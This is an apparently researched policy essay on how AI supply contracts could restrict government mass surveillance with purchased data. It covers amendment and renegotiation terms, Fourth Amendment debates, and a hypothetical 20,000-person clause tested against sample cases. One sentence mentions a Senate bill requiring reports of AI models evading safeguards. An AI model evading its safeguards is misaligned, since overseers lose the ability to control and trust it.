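An AI company that reserves the right to amend its usage policy can do so without anyone's agreement. If a new model makes it easy to identify anonymous writers, the company can forbid that use for every customer on its standard terms within days, faster than any statute could respond.

The company can loosen its terms just as quickly. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. One update can tighten some terms and loosen others, as when Anthropic in 2025 added detail on hacking by AI agents and relaxed its restrictions on political content. None of these companies needed the consent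 of the people the old wording protected.

A right to amend also works worst with large agencies, the customers who matter most for surveillance. Small businesses accept whatever policy the supplier publishes, but a large agency can insist on fixed terms, as the Pentagon did, or on a clause that overrides the supplier's policy, as GSA did. The agency sometimes has a good reason. If it has spent two years building software around a model, it would be foolish to let the supplier forbid the software's main function on a month's notice.

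A compromise would let the supplier add restrictions only for new capabilities: "The Supplier may, on 30 days' notice, restrict any use that depends on a capability released after signing. It may not restrict a use that the Model could perform at the same cost on the date of signing." The agency would keep what it paid for, and the supplier could respond to what neither side had foreseen. Without the words "at the same cost", the agency could say that the original model could already profile a whole population, only very slowly. The contract could also require the supplier to publish any relaxation of the limits 90 days before it takes effect. This would give employees, journalists and legislators time to object, though it would not stop the change.

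### Reopening terms and deadlock

Under a reopening term, neither side has the right to decide alone. Commercial contracts have long contained similar terms for large changes in cost. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, a party facing "hardship" may ask to renegotiate. If the talks fail, either side may go to court, and the judge may end the contract or adapt it. Recourse to court is essential because a duty to negotiate doesn't oblige the parties to agree. Since *Walford v. Miles* (1992), the English courts have also refused to enforce a bare agreement to negotiate.

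In a contract on AI, the event that triggers renegotiation should be something an outsider can confirm. For example: "If the Laboratory reports that any system on sale can review one person's purchased records for less than $50, the parties shall renegotiate clause 4 within 60 days." The event should depend on any system on sale, not only the supplier's own, because otherwise the supplier could force a renegotiation whenever it chose to release an update. Unlike a trigger that imposes fixed duties, this clause lets the parties choose duties that suit the technology once they have seen it, but the parties may fail to agree.

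| If the parties have not agreed after 60 days | What the agency may do meanwhile | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| The old terms continue | Anything the old words allow, at the new price | The agency |
| The agency may not use the new capability on personal records | Everything it did before the event | The supplier, and the people in the records |
| The contract ends | Nothing with this model | The side that can more easily replace the other |
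| An arbitrator sets the terms | Whatever the arbitrator allows in the interim | Usually neither |

Suppose the new capability is worth $8 million a year to the agency. If the old terms stay in force during talks, the agency gains about $670,000 a month and has a strong reason to prolong them. It will want to settle if the contract instead suspends the new use, because each month of delay then costs it that amount. The supplier may then hold out for a high price rather than a better safeguard, so the contract should give the final decision to an arbitrator whose instructions mention the people in the records.

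Suspending use during talks is the better default for surveillance, because people cannot easily recover their privacy once an agency has profiled them, while the agency can still start a useful programme three months late. Suspension would be a poor default for software that detects incoming missiles. A contract can therefore name the few uses that stop and let the rest continue.

A reopening term triggers renegotiation only when the event it names occurs. A term tied to the price of reviewing records, for example, would not require the parties to renegotiate if the next dangerous capability were recognising people by their walk. A fixed annual meeting would help, provided that the permission for personal records expires unless both sides renew it in writing.

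The contract also has to cover what happens to the agency's files after it ends. Just as section 702's transition terms kept a power in force after the statute lapsed, a supplier needs terms that keep the restriction in force, such as "Clause 4 continues to apply, after this agreement ends, to every record and profile that the Agency made with the Model." Without such terms, an agency could build profiles under strict limits during the contract and use those profiles without limits as soon as it ends.

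## Defining mass surveillance: one restriction drafted and tested

A term that keeps clause 4 in force after a contract ends is useful only if clause 4 is well drafted. A clause meant to prevent mass surveillance has to define it, and American surveillance law has no definition to use. Purchased data is the hardest part to define, because agencies can obtain so much of it without breaking any rule that a court has recognised.

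### What the law allows with purchased data

Much of this data comes from phone apps. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes how brokers pay the makers of weather, fitness and dating apps to include software that reads a phone's location. Data also comes from advertising auctions, in which an app with space for an advertisement may send the phone's coordinates to many bidders, and those who lose can keep them. Venntel, a supplier to federal agencies, has advertised access to hundreds of millions of devices and billions of location signals a day. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day, according to Just Security.

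*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* restrict the government when it compels a company to hand over location data. Neither case involved a purchase, and Resch found no court that had directly decided whether buying such data is a search.

Orin Kerr makes the best argument that agencies may buy the data, although his theory of equilibrium-adjustment might seem to point the other way. *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2021) argues that a company has common authority over its business records, much as two flatmates share authority over their kitchen and either can let the police in while the other is out. The company can therefore let the government look at its records even if its customers object, and it shows its consent by selling them voluntarily.

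Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Resch quotes, compares the purchase to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key. American courts do not let a landlord consent to a search of a tenant's home, so the strength of the comparison depends largely on whether an app company is more like a landlord or a flatmate. *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) argues that sensitive phone data remains private in practice even though brokers sell it, and that buying it can therefore violate the Fourth Amendment. As Lawfare points out, the amendment doesn't restrict the private company that collected the data, so this argument works only if the government's purchase itself counts as a search.

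*Chatrie* gives Tokson's side some support. The Supreme Court noted that people use Google's Location History as a personal journal, which makes it more their own, and a company presumably has less authority to share what belongs to its customers. Agencies can answer that hardly anyone looks at the trail of coordinates a weather app sells. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* interprets the decision as depending on how sensitive the data is and whether people shared it so that the company could use it for its own ends. On that reading, a weather app's data should qualify for protection, since people share their location to get a forecast.

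The courts may take years to settle this because few cases reach them. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* attributes the shortage to agencies working hard to keep their purchases out of court documents. Some sellers also forbid government customers to mention the data in legal proceedings.

The government's rules leave most decisions to the agency buying the data. A 2024 policy framework calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercial data, but each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans, or enough about their activities to establish a "pattern of life". Just Security criticises the framework for not listing location data as sensitive and for not considering that language models may weaken its safeguards. An agency that applied these tests only at the time of purchase could classify a file of coordinates without names as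 not sensitive, even if a model could later identify the people in it.

### Bills in Congress

The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199. The bill would forbid law enforcement and intelligence agencies from obtaining certain records about Americans, including location data, from a third party "in exchange for anything of value". This wording should last well because it mentions no technology and sets no minimum price. But it restricts only acquisition, so an agency could still run any model on records it had obtained lawfully. The bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act, still pending in July 2026, would require a warrant for such purchases.

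People who want to limit surveillance also try to do so through the annual defence bill. In 2023 the House's version banned the Pentagon from buying data without a warrant, but the final law left the ban out. For the 2027 bill, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asked Congress in October to include "robust guardrails". *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress in November to close the "data broker loophole". The full House has passed one version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). No combined text was public on 4 December, so outsiders could not tell whether the final bill would restrict AI analysis of purchased data.

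According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), a separate Senate bill from October covers companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models and report any thefts, sabotage, or "concerning" behaviour such as evading safeguards. Vincent describes nothing in the bill that would tell suppliers what the Pentagon does with Americans' records. For now, a supplier that wants to restrict how the Pentagon uses those records has to write the restriction into its contract.

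### Five cases and five definitions

Suppose a Pentagon unit has secretly bought travel, shopping and location records about 50 million Americans. It has no warrant, and it could use an AI model in any of these ways:

- **Base entrance:** Visible cameras film everyone who walks up to a base, and the model compares each face with pictures of known terrorists. About 60,000 different people use the entrance in a year.
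- **Disease tracking:** An army health office announces publicly that it is combining the vaccination and clinic records of two million people to find outbreaks.
- **One travel query:** An analyst asks who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight to New York. The model searches the records of all 50 million people and returns 40 names.
- **A million queries:** Each query asks for a summary of one named person's purchased records.
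- **Named phones:** The unit has location records for 300,000 phones but no names. The model works out who owns each phone by comparing the records with public web pages.

Most people would probably let the base check faces and the health office track disease. They would want to stop the travel query, the million summaries and the naming of phones, or at least require approval from outside the unit. The table applies five possible definitions of mass surveillance to these cases.

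| Mass surveillance means ... | Base entrance | Disease tracking | One travel query | A million queries | Named phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| surveillance that is already unlawful | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| collecting communications without authority from a statute | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| covertly acquiring bulk data on Americans without legal process | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Open to argument |
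| building profiles of people from combined data, however obtained | Allowed if the base keeps no log | Probably forbidden | Open to argument | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| examining records about more than 20,000 people a year | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on who counts as examined | Forbidden after 20,000 people | Forbidden if a nameless phone counts as a person |

A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to a contract that already limits the Pentagon to lawful uses, as Wittes (2026) argues in *The Situation*, an article that supports Anthropic's lawsuit but criticizes the company's red lines as unclear. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* adds that an agency doesn't breach such a term by doing something only arguably illegal, and that courts have decided too few national security cases to make much clearly illegal. Buying location data without a warrant, for example, is not clearly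 illegal. The ban does have the advantage of changing with the law. If the Supreme Court ruled that buying location data is a search, any later warrantless purchase made with the model's help would breach the contract.

Wittes also considers a rule that would allow surveillance of communications only where a statute authorises it. This would permit collection under section 702, which targets particular foreigners and has been approved by Congress several times, but not collection under Executive Order 12333. He calls the idea clever but rejects it, partly because it would not cover satellite images, bank transactions and medical records. It would also not cover the travel and shopping records in the test cases. Because section 702 has lapsed, lawyers could also disagree about whether a statute still "authorises" the collection that continues under its transition terms.

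His own proposal is to bar the model from covert intelligence-gathering meant to collect bulk data on many Americans without a warrant or other legal process. It covers every kind of data and applies even if the collection is legal, so it would restrict the Pentagon more than the law does. Because it applies only to covert collection, it doesn't restrict visible cameras or public health work. It would stop the unit from using the model to make its secret purchase, but the unit can buy the records without the model. Once the unit has them, this definition allows nearly everything it might do with them. It might bar using the model to match names to the phones, but only because the model would have to collect web pages about 300,000 people to do it.

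Just Security would judge surveillance by its outcome, meaning the collection and analysis of vast amounts of Americans' information, however the government got it. A ban on building profiles takes a similar approach and would prevent the million summaries. But it sets no minimum number of people, so it would also forbid a single profile of a suspected spy. It would probably forbid the health office's patient histories too. And it may miss the travel query, which searches two kinds of records about 50 million people but returns only a list of names.

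Limiting the number of people has different problems. The limit applies whatever the unit is doing, so guards would have to stop checking faces after the 20,000th visitor. For the travel query, whether the limit is exceeded depends on whether the query counts as examining 50 million people or 40. A better definition would cover analysis of data from any source, set a numerical threshold, count everyone whose records the model searches, and base its exceptions on Wittes's point about secrecy.

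### Acquisition or analysis

Wittes would oppose much of that definition, because he thinks a restriction should not cover analysis. In his view, Anthropic should try to keep Claude away from spying on Americans but should not regulate how the government handles data it has lawfully acquired. American courts often exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally. Wittes sees no need for a similar rule that would stop Claude from "thinking about" material it could not have helped to acquire.

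His best argument is that any work with large datasets about people is mass surveillance in some sense, so a ban on analysis will forbid much that nobody objects to. One of his examples is a dataset showing where Americans live in an area the military is thinking of bombing. If the restriction kept analysts from using that dataset, the military would be more likely to kill the people the restriction was supposed to protect.

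A limit on acquisition also remains effective as models improve, because an agency cannot analyse a record it never obtained, however capable its model is. Nor can hackers steal that record from the agency. Acquisitions may also be easier to audit, because a purchase usually produces a contract, an invoice and a delivery date.

But a supplier can restrict only what the agency does with the supplier's model. Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app, a purchase that did not require a language model. Agencies already hold enormous collections of records, so a clause that does not restrict analysis permits the step for which they most need AI. Wittes's rule would allow all of the millions of cheap reviews in the budget example, as long as a person bought the records.

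Amodei worries about the analysis of separate records, which he called "individually innocuous". On this view, most of the harm comes from combining the records, and a limit on each purchase may not prevent it because no single purchase looks harmful. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about rap sheets in *Reporters Committee*. According to Just Security, when analysis takes little effort, an analyst can start with a characteristic instead of a suspect and ask, for example, who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement. The Atlantic reported that Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon failed because the Pentagon still wanted to use the company's AI to analyse bulk data collected from Americans.

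The best reply to Amodei is that there is no obvious place to set a limit on analysis. The same kind of query can find a spy, a missing child or a union organiser, so any limit needs exceptions, and someone has to judge the government's purposes. Critics of Anthropic object to a company making that judgment. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that a democracy should not want either the Pentagon or a company to decide these questions.

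These arguments suit different documents. A statute can stop agencies from acquiring data whatever tools they have, so Wittes's emphasis on acquisition would work well in a law. A supplier's contract governs how a model is used, so it will do little about mass surveillance if it ignores analysis. The contract can still address his warning by exempting analysis that identifies nobody. For example, a planner could then use a map of how many Americans live on each street near a target.

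### An illustrative clause

The following clause is hypothetical. "The Model" is the supplier's AI system. "The Laboratory" is an independent body that publishes the lowest price at which any system on sale can review one person's purchased records.

1. The Agency shall not use the Model to search, combine or draw conclusions from records about more than 20,000 people in any year, however it obtained the records, unless a court order covers the additional people.
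2. "People" means anyone in the United States and American citizens elsewhere. Records are about a person if the Agency, or anyone likely to receive them, could identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. A lookup by name counts only the person named. Any other search counts everyone whose records the Model screens, or other software screens in order to choose records for the Model.
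3. The Agency breaches paragraph 1 if it intended to exceed the limit or should have foreseen that it would.
4. The limit does not apply to (a) comparing people who enter a guarded site with a list, if the Agency deletes the images of everyone who is not on it within a day; (b) health work that the Agency has announced publicly, if nobody uses the results for intelligence or law enforcement; or (c) producing totals or maps that identify nobody.
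5. If the Laboratory's price falls below a tenth of its level when the parties last agreed the limit, they shall renegotiate the limit within 60 days. Until there is a new limit, the Agency may use the Model only on records about people in open investigations, and only up to the old limit. If the parties fail to agree, the Arbitrator shall set the new limit.
6. The Arbitrator named in Schedule B, who shall hold a security clearance, decides what this clause means and may inspect the Agency's logs. The Agency shall suspend a disputed use until the Arbitrator rules, except where someone's life is in immediate danger.

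The clause gives the preferred answer in all five cases. The base and the health office can rely on exceptions. The travel query needs a court order because it screens 50 million people, although it returns only 40 names. The summaries must stop after 20,000 people, and the 300,000 phones count as people because the model can identify their owners. But the drafter had these cases in mind, so the results are weak evidence that the clause works.

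Paragraph 3 differs from OpenAI's contract, which bars only "intentional" surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* explains that the government generally treats Americans' data in its bulk purchases as incidental. Its example is the prayer app, which had 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military would have had location records on 980,000 Americans. A commander who used a model to search the whole file for foreigners might not breach OpenAI's terms. Under paragraph 3, the commander should have foreseen that a file that large would include more than 20,000 Americans.

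A foreseeability test can also be unfair to the agency. A unit might buy a file that the seller describes as entirely foreign and later find 25,000 Americans in it. Paragraph 3 excuses the unit if it had no reason to doubt the seller, but would not excuse a second search of the file after the discovery.

### The clause at three prices

In the budget example, the agency has 16,000 open cases and $10 million a year to review records. Suppose the parties sign when a review costs $600. The table shows how many people outside those cases the agency could review in a year.

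| Price of a review | Without the clause | With the clause, while the parties renegotiate | With the clause, if the limit remains 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 667 | No renegotiation | 667 |
| $10 | 984,000 | None | 4,000 |
| $0.50 | 19,984,000 | None | 4,000 |

At $600 a review, the agency's budget runs out before it reaches the limit, so the clause requires little of it beyond keeping count. A fall to $10 starts a renegotiation because the price is then below $60, a tenth of the price at signing. If the parties agree on a new limit at $10, the next renegotiation starts when the price falls below $1, so a price of fifty cents would trigger it. Each fall is measured from the price at the last agreement, so several small cuts can together start a renegotiation.

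In this example, the limit restricts the agency more than the renegotiation does. If the price fell only to $61, just above the trigger, the budget would cover about 164,000 reviews, but the agency could still examine no more than 20,000 people. Renegotiation is useful mainly because cheaper analysis may change what a sensible limit should count.

The clause still allows 4,000 reviews of people outside open cases, six times as many as the agency could afford at $600 per review. The parties could instead limit those reviews to 667, but then the agency could avoid the limit by opening more cases. Counting everyone toward the limit removes that incentive, but it lets the agency review more people outside open cases than it could before.

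### Where the clause still fails

The clause limits how many people the agency may watch, but not how closely. If a review costs $600, the budget doesn't cover even one a year for each of 20,000 people, but at fifty cents it covers 1,000 a year for each, or nearly three a day. The agency could therefore keep 20,000 people under constant watch without exceeding the limit. The parties could add a maximum number of reviews per person when they renegotiate, but the clause doesn't require them to.

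It also doesn't restrict which people the agency chooses. During the Vietnam War, according to Just Security, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights groups, anti-war demonstrators and others, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. A limit of 20,000 would have cut the files by at least four-fifths, but 20,000 files could cover the organisers of many protest movements. A contract therefore needs a separate ban on selecting people for their political or religious activity, and that ban should apply even to a single file.

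The exception for guarded sites could be read too broadly. In 2025 President Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities to police protests. If troops guarding a federal building treated the surrounding streets as part of the site, they could scan the faces of a whole crowd. Limiting the exception to places closed to the public would prevent this, but it would exclude some public buildings where a check might be reasonable.

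Paragraph 1 depends on court orders that may not exist. A contract cannot give a court the power to approve searches of purchased data. The agency could apply for an ordinary warrant in a criminal investigation, but a judge would be unlikely to issue one for the records of 50 million people. If an intelligence search had no suitable procedure, the agency could not use the exception, and the limit would in effect be absolute. Some supporters of the clause would welcome that, but an agency with a good reason to search would not. The parties could let the Arbitrator approve such searches instead, but that would give one person a power that Congress normally gives to judges.

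An agency can also avoid the restriction by using another tool. Paragraph 2 counts people screened by other software only if that software chooses records for the Model, so an analyst could run the mosque query in an ordinary database without sending the results to the Model. The Pentagon could also turn to another supplier. In May 2026 it announced deals with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

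The Pentagon would probably refuse to sign this clause, since it rejected Anthropic's two much shorter restrictions. It might object most to the Arbitrator, who could suspend a use that military lawyers had approved. A version without the Arbitrator would be easier to negotiate, but then the Pentagon would decide for itself whether a search of 50 million people that returns 40 names counts as a search of only 40 people.
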